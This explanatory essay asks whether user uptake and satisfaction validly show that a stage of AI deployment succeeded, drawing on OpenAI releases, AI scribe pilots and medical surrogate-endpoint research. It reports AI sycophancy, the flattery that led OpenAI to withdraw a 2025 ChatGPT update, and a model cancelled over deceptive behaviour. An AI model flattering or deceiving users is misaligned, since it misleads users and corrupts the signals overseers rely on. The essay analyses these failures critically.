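# Whether user uptake is a valid success criterion for staged AI deployment

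## Staged deployment and the signals users give

Staged deployment means releasing an AI system to successively larger or less restricted groups of people. At the end of each stage, the developer makes a release decision to widen access, keep it the same or withdraw the system. A success criterion is a condition that a stage must meet for the developer to widen access. Developers may require good test scores or a month without incidents. Another common criterion is that people took up the system, kept using it and said they liked it.

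The gaps between stages are meant to allow time to look for problems while the system can still harm only a few people. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), which compares ways of releasing models, mentions watching for malicious users and studying possible harms as uses for this time. There is no standard interval, and serious research on social effects generally takes weeks or months, sometimes years.

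### From staff to everyone

A chatbot usually goes first to staff, then to invited testers, then to a small random share of users as a test, then to a growing percentage of users, and finally to everyone. OpenAI described its own version of this process in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), after withdrawing an April 2025 ChatGPT update for sycophancy, the tendency of a model to flatter users or agree with them too readily.

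OpenAI tests a new version internally with sets of questions on mathematics, coding and general usefulness. Experienced staff talk to it in sessions the company calls "vibe checks". Staff also run safety evaluations, which test whether a system can cause specified harms, such as helping a malicious user or answering badly when someone asks about suicide.

Invited testers are outsiders who know the product is unfinished. ChatGPT updates did not always go through this stage, and in 2025 OpenAI promised to add an opt-in "alpha" phase in some cases. Limiting access to invited users can also be a security measure. According to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026), when Google announced its Gemini 4 Carbon model on 28 October 2026, it at first gave access only to a group of trusted cyber defenders.

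The next stage is the A/B test, in which the company picks a small share of its users at random, gives half of them the new version (B) and keeps the other half on the old one (A). Because the assignment is random, the groups should be alike in everything else, and a difference too large to be chance must come from the change. Suppose 10,000 people in each group rate one answer, and 60% of group A and 62% of group B press thumbs up. If the versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large less than once in 200 tests, so the company can reasonably conclude that users like B better. With 500 people in each group, chance would produce a gap at least that large about half the time. OpenAI compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. The test shows only which version did better on the things the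 company measured.

In a percentage rollout, the company gives the new version to, say, 5% of users, then 25%, then everyone, and stops if something breaks. By this stage the engineers have mostly finished comparing versions and are watching for faults that appear only with many users. OpenAI's rollout in April 2025 took two days, far less than weeks or months, though the comparison is a little unfair because a company that runs the model on its own computers can restore the old version in about a day, as OpenAI did.

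Some organisations skip the stages. *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* describes a health system that, on a single date, gave thousands of clinicians an AI scribe, which is software that listens to their conversations with patients and drafts the medical note.

### Who makes the release decision

In the process OpenAI described in 2025, its own staff ran the tests, read the results and decided whether to release. A bad result on direct harm by malicious users could block a launch, whereas OpenAI mostly used its tests for invented facts and deception to track progress over time. Large developers also have safety frameworks, which are written policies that tie wider release to test results. Developers sometimes decide against release. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had cancelled a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over deceptive behaviour,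 according to Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026).

More people may have a say when a hospital buys a system. *Navigating Collective Bargaining Barriers to the Implementation of AI Scribe Technology* (Wright, Seaters and DeLemos, 2026) describes how the University of California Davis Medical Center introduced an AI scribe from the company Abridge for its nurse practitioners and physician assistants. These staff belong to unions, and California law requires a public university to negotiate before it changes their working conditions. The two sides agreed on an 11-week pilot with 15 clinicians in the summer of 2025. A committee of senior doctors, lawyers and other managers approved and monitored the pilot. The medical centre reported the results to the unions, which agreed to wider use.

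The unions had no A/B test to rely on. The 15 pilot clinicians spent a mean of 6 minutes on a note, compared with 14 minutes for 98 colleagues outside the pilot. But the pilot clinicians all worked in primary care, while their colleagues worked in paediatrics, women's health and specialty clinics, so the scribe may account for most of that gap or little of it.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford University report, proposed taking part of the choice away from the developer by having a neutral "staged release board" pick the people and organisations that get early access. Auditors who depend on the developer for access may fear losing it if they publish unflattering results. A neutral board could also choose early users who would bring out a wider range of uses. The same worry applies to user signals, because testers who volunteer, or whom the developer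 picks, are likely to want the system to work already.

### What the developer counts

Users give four kinds of signals. Uptake is how many of the people who could use a system do so, how often they use it, and how much they use it for. Acceptance means that a user adopts a particular output, such as a suggested line of code, or agrees to use the system at all. Satisfaction is what users say they think of the system, and retention is the share of them who come back after a day, a week or a month.

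The table shows how each signal is recorded for a chatbot, a coding assistant and a hospital tool. The ChatGPT column draws on OpenAI's 2025 account of its release process and two other OpenAI posts, *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) and *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). The Copilot column draws on GitHub's documentation for organisations that buy the assistant.

| Signal | ChatGPT | GitHub Copilot | Abridge scribe at UC Davis |
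|---|---|---|---|
| Uptake | People who sent a message in the past seven days | People who used Copilot in a day, a week or 28 days | Visits in which the clinician used the scribe: 5,403 of 8,100 |
| Acceptance | Opening an account | Suggestions accepted, as a share of suggestions shown | Share of the drafted text that the clinician kept: 78% on average |
| Satisfaction | Thumbs up or down; choice between two answers | Surveys that the employer runs | A survey that Abridge ran |
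| Retention | Whether a user returns daily, weekly or monthly | No return rate as such; daily records for each user, from which the employer can work one out | Not among the pilot's four measures; the visit records would yield it |

Small choices about what to count change uptake figures a good deal. All 15 UC Davis clinicians used the scribe in at least 30% of visits, so uptake was 100% counted by clinician, but it was 67% counted by visit. *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*, an account of the Cleveland Clinic's rollout, points out that some of a scribe's benefits grow with the share of visits in which the clinician uses it, and that studies define adoption differently.

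Acceptance is a loose measure of whether developers use suggested code. GitHub counts a click on "apply to file", "insert at cursor" or the Copy button as one acceptance, however many blocks of code the answer contained, and it does not count copying from the keyboard. The count therefore includes code that a developer copies with the button and then discards, but misses code copied with Ctrl+C and shipped. Abridge's figure comes closer to real use because it compares the draft with the note as the clinician left it. But Abridge did not tell the hospital what the clinicians changed or where, and a note can score 90% whether the clinician corrected a drug dose or cut some small talk.

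OpenAI reports that ChatGPT users send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start. The figure excludes anyone who sent no messages in the 28 days after opening an account. The exclusion is defensible because growth can't be computed from zero, but it means the 50% applies only to people who used the product soon after signing up.

### What people do and what they say

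Uptake, acceptance and retention measure what users do, whereas satisfaction is self-reported, even when users report it by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button.

Usage logs don't record why people use a tool or leave it off. The UC Davis clinicians left the scribe off in a third of their visits, and neither the hospital nor Abridge collected data on why. Optional use makes the logs even harder to interpret. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* explains that in the Stanford emergency department, which introduced a scribe in stages, each doctor chose whether to use it at each visit. A doctor who turns the scribe off for a confusing case may think well of it for every other case.

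Users can give reasons for their opinions, but the opinions collected depend on who answers and who asks. In *AI-Powered Ambient Scribe Technology Experiences Among Emergency Physicians*, a pilot survey, 9 of the 14 doctors who replied (64%) were satisfied or very satisfied. With so few replies, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 84%. At UC Davis, the vendor wrote the survey, did not share the questions with the hospital, and analysed the answers.

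Companies often infer users' opinions from their behaviour. GitHub tells managers that a rising acceptance rate "suggests increasing trust and usefulness", though it also advises them to add surveys. OpenAI says it tracks whether people return to ChatGPT because returning shows that the product is useful enough to come back to. In the same post, OpenAI says it does not measure success by time spent or clicks, because a short visit is often a sign that the product worked. The post does not explain why return visits would not be ambiguous in the same way.

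### GPT-2, GPT-3 and the private beta

OpenAI paid almost no attention to any of this in the first well-known staged release of a language model. In 2019 it released GPT-2, which generates text, in four sizes over nine months, from 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in February to 1.5 billion in November. Its final report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), explains that the intervals gave it time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. Between releases, OpenAI and its partners watched online forums for talk of misuse, considered which malicious groups had the skill to use the model, and studied bias, how credible people found the text and how well software could detect it.

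When OpenAI released the largest GPT-2 model, it published the findings that informed its decision. They concerned credibility, misuse and detection, and none was a count of users. Partners at Cornell University had asked people to score the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million one 6.72 and the largest 6.91. OpenAI treated higher credibility as a risk, since convincing text is useful to a propagandist, so the small last increase made it more inclined to release the largest model. Other partners had shown that extremist groups could adapt the model to produce propaganda. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the largest model's text, which the company considered too low for the detector to be used alone. OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

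OpenAI could not have taken GPT-2 back, because anyone could download it. Keeping a model on the developer's own computers avoids that problem only while the files stay there. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, and the model's files leaked 12 days later.

OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own machines. From June 2020 it let outside developers send the model text and get text back, which meant it could monitor their use and cut them off. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) says that GPT-3 and its successor InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained further to follow users' intentions, "began as private betas" with few users. Quotas and rate limits capped each customer's use, and the company reviewed incidents and major releases afterwards. Some of its early rules turned out to be wrong. For example, OpenAI had limited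 the length of generated text for fear of political disinformation, but a pilot with a few customers showed that the limits had little effect on policy violations.

OpenAI ended the waiting list once it was more confident that it could detect and respond to misuse, which is still a safety criterion. But the same post reports that developers "overwhelmingly prefer" InstructGPT to the original GPT-3, and offers this as evidence that safety work can also make a model more useful. It also cautions that what serves a user may not serve society. By 2025, user approval was a formal part of the process, measured by A/B tests. Part of the reason is probably technical. A company that hosts its model gets a log of what every user does, and OpenAI had no such log in 2019.

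### User numbers as achievements

Companies now announce the same counts to the public. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), from its developer conference in September, cites "our collective 1.2B weekly users". A month later Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced that its Gemini app had passed one billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier, and called it the fastest-growing product in Google's history. The two figures are not comparable, because someone who opens an app once a month is counted in every monthly total but missing from most weekly ones. Rijo notes that Alphabet gave no daily figure.

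Some of these announcements go further and treat use as proof of benefit. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's CEO, told investors in the *Q1 2026 earnings call* that people "love" the AI features in Google Search and are coming back to Search more, citing both satisfaction and retention. An earlier 2026 post by OpenAI says that people spend four times as long in ChatGPT as in the next largest AI app, a measure the company had set aside the year before. The 2026 post on ChatGPT's adoption describes its data on who uses the product, and how much, as showing "how AI is benefiting a large swath of humanity", but it infers that benefit from data about messages and accounts.

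If people adopt an AI system, keep using it and say they like it, does that show that a stage of its release has succeeded and that the developer can safely give it to more people? If it shows only part of that, which harms would not show up in these signals, and what else would the developer have to measure?

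## What makes a measure a valid test of success

A developer who calls a stage of a release a success may mean any of five things: people want the system, it does the task its makers built it for, it benefits its users, it doesn't harm users or anyone else, or the release is safe to widen. A release is safe to widen if the developer has good reason to expect no serious harm in the next group, which will be larger and probably more varied.

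Whether a system works, whether it is safe, whether people want it and whether it benefits anyone are separate questions. Suppose a hospital installs a program that checks prescriptions for dangerous combinations of drugs. The program catches nearly all of them, but its warnings sit in a menu that no doctor opens. It works and harms nobody, but nobody wants it and no patient is better off. *Adoption Telemetry* (Young, 2026) makes a similar point about AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps. The intended users of an agent can abandon it even if it passes every benchmark, and its benchmark scores won't change when they do.

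Suppose a popular health chatbot is patient, sounds sure of itself and gets one drug dose in twenty wrong. Most users can't check a dose, so they rate it highly and come back the next day, and some of them will come to harm. Harm can also fall on people who never use the system. A program that writes fake reviews may please the shop owners who use it and earn them money at their customers' expense. A maths tutor may do well in every respect with 500 adult volunteers, but that is little evidence of what will happen when the next stage includes eleven-year-olds.

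User signals are most directly evidence of whether people want a system, but the decision to widen its release should depend on whether doing so is safe. A developer who uses uptake as the success criterion is treating evidence of demand as evidence of safety.

### Proxies and validity

A proxy is a measure people use in place of what they care about because it is quicker or easier to obtain. A developer can count thumbs-up clicks within hours, but finding out whether the answers were true takes experts and time. Validity is the degree to which a measure supports the conclusion someone draws from it, so a measure can be valid for one conclusion and not another. Thumbs-up clicks are decent evidence that people liked an answer but weak evidence that it was true.

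More data does not fix this. If the earlier A/B example had ten million people in each group instead of 10,000, the developer could be more certain that people liked the new version better, but would know no more about its accuracy.

A proxy is not a valid test of success just because it usually correlates with the goal. Answers that users like are probably truer on average than answers they dislike, if only because some users spot errors and rate those answers lower. But a release decision concerns a change to the system, and a change can raise the ratings without making the answers truer.

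### Surrogate endpoints

Medical researchers have worked on this problem for decades because the results they care about are slow to arrive. A clinical endpoint is a result that matters to the patient, such as how they feel or how long they live. A surrogate endpoint is a measure that stands in for it, as blood pressure might for strokes. Weir and Taylor (2022) explain in *Informed decision-making* that surrogates make trials smaller, quicker and cheaper, and get new treatments to patients sooner. A developer who runs a two-week A/B test instead of a year-long study has similar reasons.

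In *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989), the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict criterion, that a test of whether a treatment changes the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it changes the clinical endpoint. For example, if blood pressure is the surrogate for stroke, a drug and a placebo that leave patients with the same blood pressure should also leave them with the same risk of stroke, and if the pressures differ, the risks should differ too.

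According to Weir and Taylor, a valid surrogate must predict the endpoint, and a change in the surrogate must bring a change in the average risk. The surrogate must also capture the treatment's whole effect, so among patients with the same blood pressure, the risk of stroke must be the same whether they took the drug or the placebo.

User satisfaction could plausibly predict accuracy, but to be a valid surrogate for it, satisfaction must also capture the new version's whole effect on accuracy, which is a much harder condition to meet. Among equally satisfied chatbot users, those on the new version must be as likely to have received a wrong answer as those on the old one. This condition fails if the new version is more sycophantic, because flattery can satisfy a user whom the answer has misled.

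*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* describes Prentice's criterion as a very high and probably unrealistic standard, and *Survival and Surrogate Biomarkers in Interventional Oncology Trials* calls it impractical for most trials. Statisticians have since adopted a less strict approach, in which they pool many trials and estimate how well a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the clinical endpoint. They can also calculate the smallest improvement in the surrogate that would justify expecting any improvement for patients. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, whose guidance Weir and Taylor quote, warns against relying only on a link between the two measures in individual patients, especially when the data come from a single trial.

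An AI developer could copy this by measuring how each of 30 past updates changed the thumbs-up rate and the error rate, then checking whether the two changes were correlated. But it would have to measure errors for at least those 30 updates, which the proxy was supposed to make unnecessary.

### A heart drug that passed its proxy test

People who have survived a heart attack often have extra heartbeats, and those with many of them are more likely to die suddenly. By the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed the extra beats, but nobody knew whether suppressing them saved lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this, and its *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the first results.

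The investigators recruited 2,309 patients who had at least six extra beats an hour but few or no symptoms. They tried up to three drugs on each patient and used a portable heart monitor to see whether the beats went away. The beats went away in 1,727 patients (75%), and only those patients entered the main trial, where the investigators randomly gave them either the drug or a placebo. Every patient in the main trial had therefore passed the proxy test, rather like an update that has done better in an A/B test.

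Over an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 taking matching placebos (3.0%). The investigators stopped giving both drugs. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reported a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated.

The extra beats did predict death, and the drugs did suppress them. But the drugs also affected the heart in another way that counting extra beats could not detect, so the count did not measure the treatment's whole effect. Tracking milder problems would not have revealed the harm either, because fainting, heart failure and repeat heart attacks were about equally common in both groups.

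CAST is the standard cautionary tale, but it is easy to overgeneralize, and it doesn't show that every proxy fails. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, doctors have wrongly applied its result to patients with heart conditions that the trial never covered. *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* lists several other failures, including fluoride treatment that made bones denser while fractures increased. Medicine still uses surrogates. Weir and Taylor recommend wider use of conditional approval, in which regulators accept a surrogate provisionally and reassess the treatment once trials have measured patient outcomes. This resembles a staged release in which the developer has to measure outcomes before the next stage.

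### Satisfied patients and their survival

Health insurers and hospitals also use patients' ratings of their doctors, a measure much closer to user signals. *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) compared these ratings with what happened to the patients afterwards. In a US national survey, 51,946 adults answered questions about whether their doctors listened, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time with them, and rated their care out of ten. The study also used death records for 36,428 of these people, covering an average of 3.9 years.

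Fenton and colleagues compared the most satisfied quarter of patients with the least satisfied quarter, adjusting for factors such as age, income, insurance and existing illness. The most satisfied patients spent 8.8% more on health care in the following year. They also had a 26% higher risk of dying, though the data are consistent with anything from 5% to 53%. The researchers suggested that doctors may keep patients happy by agreeing to unnecessary tests and drugs, some of which do harm.

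Patients weren't randomly assigned to be satisfied, and sicker people may depend more on their doctors and like them more for it, which could explain the link with mortality. However, when Fenton and colleagues left out the patients in the worst health, the mortality gap grew from 26% to 44%. *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample* (Jerant, Fiscella and colleagues, 2019), by some of the same researchers, covered 92,952 people and 907 deaths. It found no link after adjusting only for social factors such as age and income. After it also adjusted for health, the most satisfied quarter had 57% higher odds of dying than the least satisfied quarter. The researchers argue that if satisfied patients had simply been sicker, adjusting for health would have shrunk the link rather than produced it.

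I'm not convinced that this settles the matter, because the health adjustment relied on patients' own reports.

A cheerful person may rate both their doctor and their own health generously, in which case the adjustment would compare them with people who are actually healthier. The link also appeared only in women, which nobody had predicted.

Other findings count against the idea that needless care explains the deaths. *Methodological Considerations When Studying the Association between Patient-Reported Care Experiences and Mortality* (Xu, Buta and colleagues, 2015) used the same survey years as Fenton and colleagues. It found the link between satisfaction and mortality only for deaths that medical care could not have prevented. More than half of the patients also moved to a different satisfaction quartile within a year, so one rating is a poor guide to several years of care. In *Association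 of Low-Value Care Exposure With Health Care Experience Ratings*, patients whose doctors provided more low-value care did not give better ratings. RAND's *Examining the Role of Patient Experience Surveys in Measuring Health Care Quality* concludes that better patient experience often goes with better clinical results.

So the evidence that satisfying patients raises their risk of death is weak. But satisfaction can stand in for survival only if satisfied patients live longer, and neither of the two large samples shows that.

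### What a user test does to 100 updates

An invented example shows what a success criterion has to do. A developer has 100 candidate updates, 20 harmful and 80 good, but does not know which are which. It tries each one on users and releases those they like. Of the 80 good updates, 48 (60%) pass. How well the test works then depends on how many harmful updates also pass.

| Harmful updates that pass | All updates that pass | Harmful share of those that pass |
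|---|---|---|
| 4 of 20 (20%) | 52 | about 8% |
| 12 of 20 (60%) | 60 | 20% |
| 16 of 20 (80%) | 64 | 25% |

In a hypothetical set of 100 updates, 20 are harmful and 60% of the good ones pass a user test. If 60% of the harmful updates also pass, the test achieves nothing, because 20% of the released updates are still harmful. If 80% of the harmful updates pass because users like the harmful trait, as they might with flattery, the result is worse than having no test, because 25% of the released updates are harmful. The test then blocks four harmful updates and 32 good ones, and 16 of the 64 it releases are harmful. Choosing 64 updates at random would release about 13 harmful ones on average.

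The general rule follows from the counts. Suppose there are *H* harmful updates and *G* good ones, and that a share *h* of the harmful ones and a share *g* of the good ones pass. Then *H* × *h* harmful updates and *G* × *g* good ones get through, so

harmful ÷ good after the test = (*H* ÷ *G*) × (*h* ÷ *g*).

Here *H* ÷ *G* is 20 ÷ 80, or one harmful update for every four good ones. Among the released updates, the ratio falls to one for every twelve when *h* ÷ *g* is one third, and rises to one for every three when *h* ÷ *g* is four thirds. A test makes the released updates safer on average only if harmful updates pass less often than good ones.

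A stricter test reduces the harmful share of released updates only if it lowers the pass rate for harmful updates proportionally more than the pass rate for good ones. Suppose a fifth of candidate updates are harmful. If 6% of the good updates and 8% of the harmful ones passed, a quarter of the released updates would be harmful, the same share as if 60% and 80% had passed. To get that share down to 1% while still passing 60% of the good updates, the test could pass no more than about 2.4% of the harmful ones.

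The developer can't calculate the ratio from its user data, which show only that 52, 60 or 64 updates passed. By that count, the most dangerous case looks the most successful. To estimate the ratio, the developer needs another way to tell which updates are harmful, and then has to check how users respond to them.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop measuring well once people make it a target. A developer who releases whatever users like will soon learn which kinds of change do well in tests. Its teams will build more of those and drop the kinds that do badly, whether the changes improve the answers or merely flatter people. As a result, the pass rate for harmful updates in the example would rise over time, even if nobody cheated.

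People can change their behavior when they are judged by a measure. Fenton and colleagues cite earlier research in which doctors whose pay depended more on patient satisfaction were more likely to order extras such as advanced scans for new back pain. Young warns that staff who know their employer is measuring AI adoption can put on a show of it, using the tool often without relying on it for anything.

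A proxy can therefore stop being valid. A developer might find that thumbs-up rates tracked accuracy well across its last 30 updates, then start choosing updates by thumbs-up rate and find that the rates no longer track accuracy well. The developer would have to repeat the check after changing how it uses the measure.

### Minimum, factor or sole test

How much damage a weak proxy does depends on how the developer uses it. One option is to require every update to reach a minimum user rating and also pass every other test. The minimum can then block a release, but it can never let through an update that another test would have stopped. It may also block some good updates, such as one that makes a chatbot admit more often that it doesn't know. Used this way, user signals only have to be valid evidence of whether people want the system, which is what they measure best.

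When a developer combines user ratings with other results in a weighted score, a high rating can make up for a poor safety result. If safety and user rating each count for half, an update that scores 4 out of 10 for safety and 9 from users averages 6.5. It beats an update that scores 7 for safety and 5 from users, which averages 6. A required minimum of 6 for safety would rule out the first update, whatever its user rating.

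If user approval is the sole test of an update, the test works only if harmful updates pass less often than good ones. User signals must therefore be valid evidence of safety as well as popularity. RAND's reviewers make a weaker claim for patient surveys, which they consider a suitable complement to measures of clinical care and its results.

### Grading how deeply people use a system

Better measures of use might give stronger evidence that people benefit from a system, and not only that they want it. The consultancy PolyWise Partners published Young's method in August 2026 for employers who want to know whether an AI tool has changed how their staff work. An ordinary count of active users doesn't distinguish someone who tries the tool twice a week from someone who has reorganised their job around it. Young cites figures from ActivTrak, a workforce analytics company that tracked more than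 120,000 workers. Of those who used AI, 82% kept using it from one quarter to the next, but only about 2% had built it firmly into their work.

The method sorts users into five stages with the help of usage logs.

| Stage | What the logs show |
|---|---|
| Notice | The user has access but has not used the tool |
| Attempt | At least one use |
| Navigate | Use in at least 3 different weeks |
| Transform | Use in at least 6 weeks, with 12 or more turns in at least 60% of sessions and at least 55% of tasks succeeding |
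| Embed | Everything in Transform, plus use in at least 90% of the weeks since the first use |

Young tested the method on simulated groups of 167 users over 149 days. In two of the groups, at least 98% of people became regular users, so an ordinary dashboard would have rated them about equally. The method distinguished them because a quarter of one group reached the two deepest stages, while nobody in the other did.

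The overall score, a weighted average of the stages, did less well. Two groups both scored 49.9 out of 100, though one used the tool for simple things and succeeded about 70% of the time, while the other tried harder things and succeeded about 35% of the time. Young therefore advises against reporting the score alone.

Young says the thresholds are proposals that nobody has validated. For example, there is no evidence that regular use begins at three weeks. Young also designed the simulated groups and the thresholds together, so the test shows only that the software can separate groups it was built to separate. Validating the method would mean applying it in real companies and checking whether the teams it places in the deepest stage go on working differently, much as researchers check a surrogate against patient outcomes.

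Even with validated thresholds, the stages would measure how far a tool has entered people's work, and a harmful tool can do that too. Young requires an agent to pass safety and capability tests before anyone measures its adoption. If staff avoid a bad agent, low use reflects only their good judgement. The method also cannot detect when staff approve an agent's work without reading it. Because tasks get finished and nobody overrides the agent, the current version would score this more favourably than any other failure Young describes.

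## The argument for judging a release by its users

To conclude from user signals that a stage of a release succeeded, and not only that people want the system, a developer needs four premises:

1. Users can tell whether the system serves them.
2. Users are free to stop, and they keep using the system only if they judge that it serves them.
3. The people who use the system are the people who bear its effects.
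4. What holds in a small, early stage will hold in the next one.

If all four are true, high uptake shows that the stage succeeded, and the developer can reasonably widen access.

Suppose a company gives 1,000 adults a free AI guitar teacher, and 700 still use it after three months. They can hear whether their playing has improved and can stop whenever they like, so most of those who stayed presumably think the lessons help. The lessons affect almost nobody else, and the next 50,000 learners will probably be much like the first 1,000. Uptake is a sensible success criterion here, and a year-long trial would be a waste of money.

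The argument fails for other products. Someone who files a tax return with a chatbot's help may not learn of a mistake until an audit two years later. Staff whose employer requires an AI tool can't stop using it, whatever they think of it.

The premises don't have to be exactly true, but how accurate they must be depends on the harm at stake. Suppose 35 of the 700 guitar learners have sore wrists because the app teaches a bad hand position. They assume every beginner does, so they keep playing and the count stays at 700. At the same rate, 1,750 of the next 50,000 people would get sore wrists. The company might accept that and correct the lessons later, but it could not accept the same numbers if the injury were permanent.

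### Why uptake looks like the right test

The least disputable reason for looking at uptake is that a system benefits nobody if nobody uses it. However, this shows only that success requires some use.

Users also know things that a developer doesn't. A tester can check whether an answer is correct, but not whether the person wanted an answer, reassurance or somebody to argue with. In its August 2025 post on what it optimizes ChatGPT for, OpenAI wrote that it cares whether people leave "having done what you came for", and usually only the user knows what they came for.

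Real use also exposes faults that testers did not imagine. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited use inside the company revealed failures that its tests had missed. OpenAI then paused access, added safeguards and restored access. This is a strong reason to release in stages but a weak reason to judge a stage by its uptake, because OpenAI found the failures by monitoring what the model did, which it would have needed to do however many people liked the model.

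The remaining reason is moral. If adults have tried a system and chosen to keep using it, anyone who wants to take it away on the ground that it is bad for them ought to explain why the users' choice shouldn't settle the matter.

### What a choice reveals

An economic theory appears to support the first two premises. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining people's preferences by what they choose, without reference to what goes on in their minds. In the simplest version, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), a person counts X as at least as good as Y if they choose X from a set of options that also contains Y. On this definition, a woman who asks a chatbot about a rash, when she could have searched the web or asked a friend, has ranked the chatbot at least as high as either, and we can know this without surveying her or guessing at her feelings.

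Inferring a user's welfare from her choices takes one more step. According to *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* (2025), philosophers and welfare economists frequently assume that they can reliably infer preferences from choices, and often rely on the view that people are well off to the extent that their preferences are satisfied. If both assumptions hold, a system that people keep choosing makes them better off, and usage logs are enough evidence of this.

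The first difficulty is that a choice shows only which of the available options a person prefers. If the woman with the rash can't see a doctor for three weeks, her use of the chatbot shows that she prefers it to waiting with no advice, but its advice could still be poor. Usage logs record that she used the chatbot but not what else she could have done. This point also helps the case for uptake, because withdrawing the chatbot would leave her with an option she likes less.

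The philosopher Daniel Hausman raises the more damaging objection that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Someone may choose between two sweets by taste alone, but a student's choice of university course depends on what they think it will lead to. Much of what people ask of AI systems also depends on beliefs about the result. Someone who uses ChatGPT to understand their lab results, one of the uses that OpenAI suggests, wants a correct explanation and believes they will get one. If the explanation is wrong, their repeated use reflects a false belief, and the system is failing to satisfy the preference that led them to use it.

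A common fix for this argument is to count only informed preferences, those a person would have after thinking calmly and carefully with all the relevant facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there seems to be no easy way to work these out from a person's actual preferences and circumstances. A developer could try to approximate them by telling half its users how often the system gets lab results wrong and seeing how many stay. That would be a much better test than ordinary uptake, but the developer would have to measure the error rate first.

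Economists disagree about how much of the theory to keep. Most have not followed Samuelson in removing the mind from preferences. Fanciullo, in *On Sense and Preference*, argues that economists can't rely for guidance about welfare on either revealed preferences or latent preferences, which are roughly those people would show if they made no mistakes. Fanciullo attributes the problem to economists using "preference" in two senses without distinguishing them. A developer needn't take a side. Uptake supports a conclusion about welfare only where users' beliefs about the system are roughly true, which experiments can test.

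### Respecting choices and learning from them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines paternalism as interfering with someone's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, because you believe it will do them good. Many philosophers think this needs special justification when the person is an adult of sound mind. John Stuart Mill held that a person's own way of arranging their life is best because it is their own, even if another way would be better in itself. Kantian philosophers object that overruling an adult fails to respect them as someone who can reason.

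Applied to AI, the argument is that a safety team has no right to overrule 700 contented users. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive takes a similar view of how people should use the company's products (Altman, 2026). He wants to give users the autonomy they need and to allow as much as the company reasonably can, while minimising harm.

Mill's own example of a damaged bridge shows the limit of the objection. A man is about to walk onto the bridge, and you can't warn him because you don't share a language. You may hold him back until you find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, a "soft" paternalist would let him. Users who can't detect a wrong drug dose are like the man who doesn't know about the damage. Delaying the next stage until the developer can warn them doesn't override their choice, because they never chose that risk. The same reasoning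 would not justify taking the system away from people who understand and accept the risk.

Some reasons for holding back a release aren't paternalistic. One is to protect people who don't use the system. Another is that the next stage will include children, and Mill thought that in their case the burden of proof falls on those who oppose protection.

It also matters who is withholding access. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a father who doubts that one of his children can manage money and so leaves that child's share to a sibling to spend on the child's behalf. That child had no legal claim to the money, so it's hard to see how the father interfered with their liberty. The 50,000 people waiting for the next stage don't have a claim on an unreleased product either. Anti-paternalism therefore has more force against a government ban, or against withdrawing something people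 already rely on, than against a company that keeps access at 1,000 users for another month.

Even a successful argument against paternalism supports people's right to choose but doesn't show that they chose well. One can defend an adult's right to smoke without treating cigarette sales as evidence that cigarettes are safe. Similarly, a developer who says "our users are adults and they like it" may be giving a good reason not to interfere with them, but still needs evidence that the release stage succeeded.

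### What OpenAI has said

OpenAI's main public defence of releasing systems to learn from them is *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in early March 2025. The company wrote that it used to expect artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do any mental task as well as a person, to arrive in one sudden jump. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and concludes that the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. It calls this "iterative deployment" and argues that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". The aims are to understand safety and misuse better, give society time to adapt and let people have the benefits.

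That case does not depend on people liking the product. OpenAI would learn just as much from iterative deployment, and perhaps more, if the users were angry. OpenAI described lessons from earlier models as useful but not definitive for later ones, which is a weaker claim than the fourth premise. It also expected that it might restrict a model to trusted users or test it in controlled settings if the risks became unacceptable.

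OpenAI's August 2025 post comes closer to the first two premises. In it, OpenAI rejected time spent as a measure but kept return visits. It also wrote that its goals are "aligned with yours", reasoning that if ChatGPT genuinely helps people, they will want it to do more for them and will subscribe for the long term. OpenAI repeated in January 2026 that it doesn't optimise for time spent.

Even if a helpful product attracts subscribers, a developer can't infer from subscriptions that the product is helping people. People also subscribe out of habit, for company, or because their colleagues do.

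OpenAI doesn't seem to fully believe the second premise either. On the day of the post, it began showing reminders to take a break during long sessions. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein call this kind of reminder a nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that leaves all the options open. If people kept chatting only when they judged it worthwhile, they wouldn't need these reminders.

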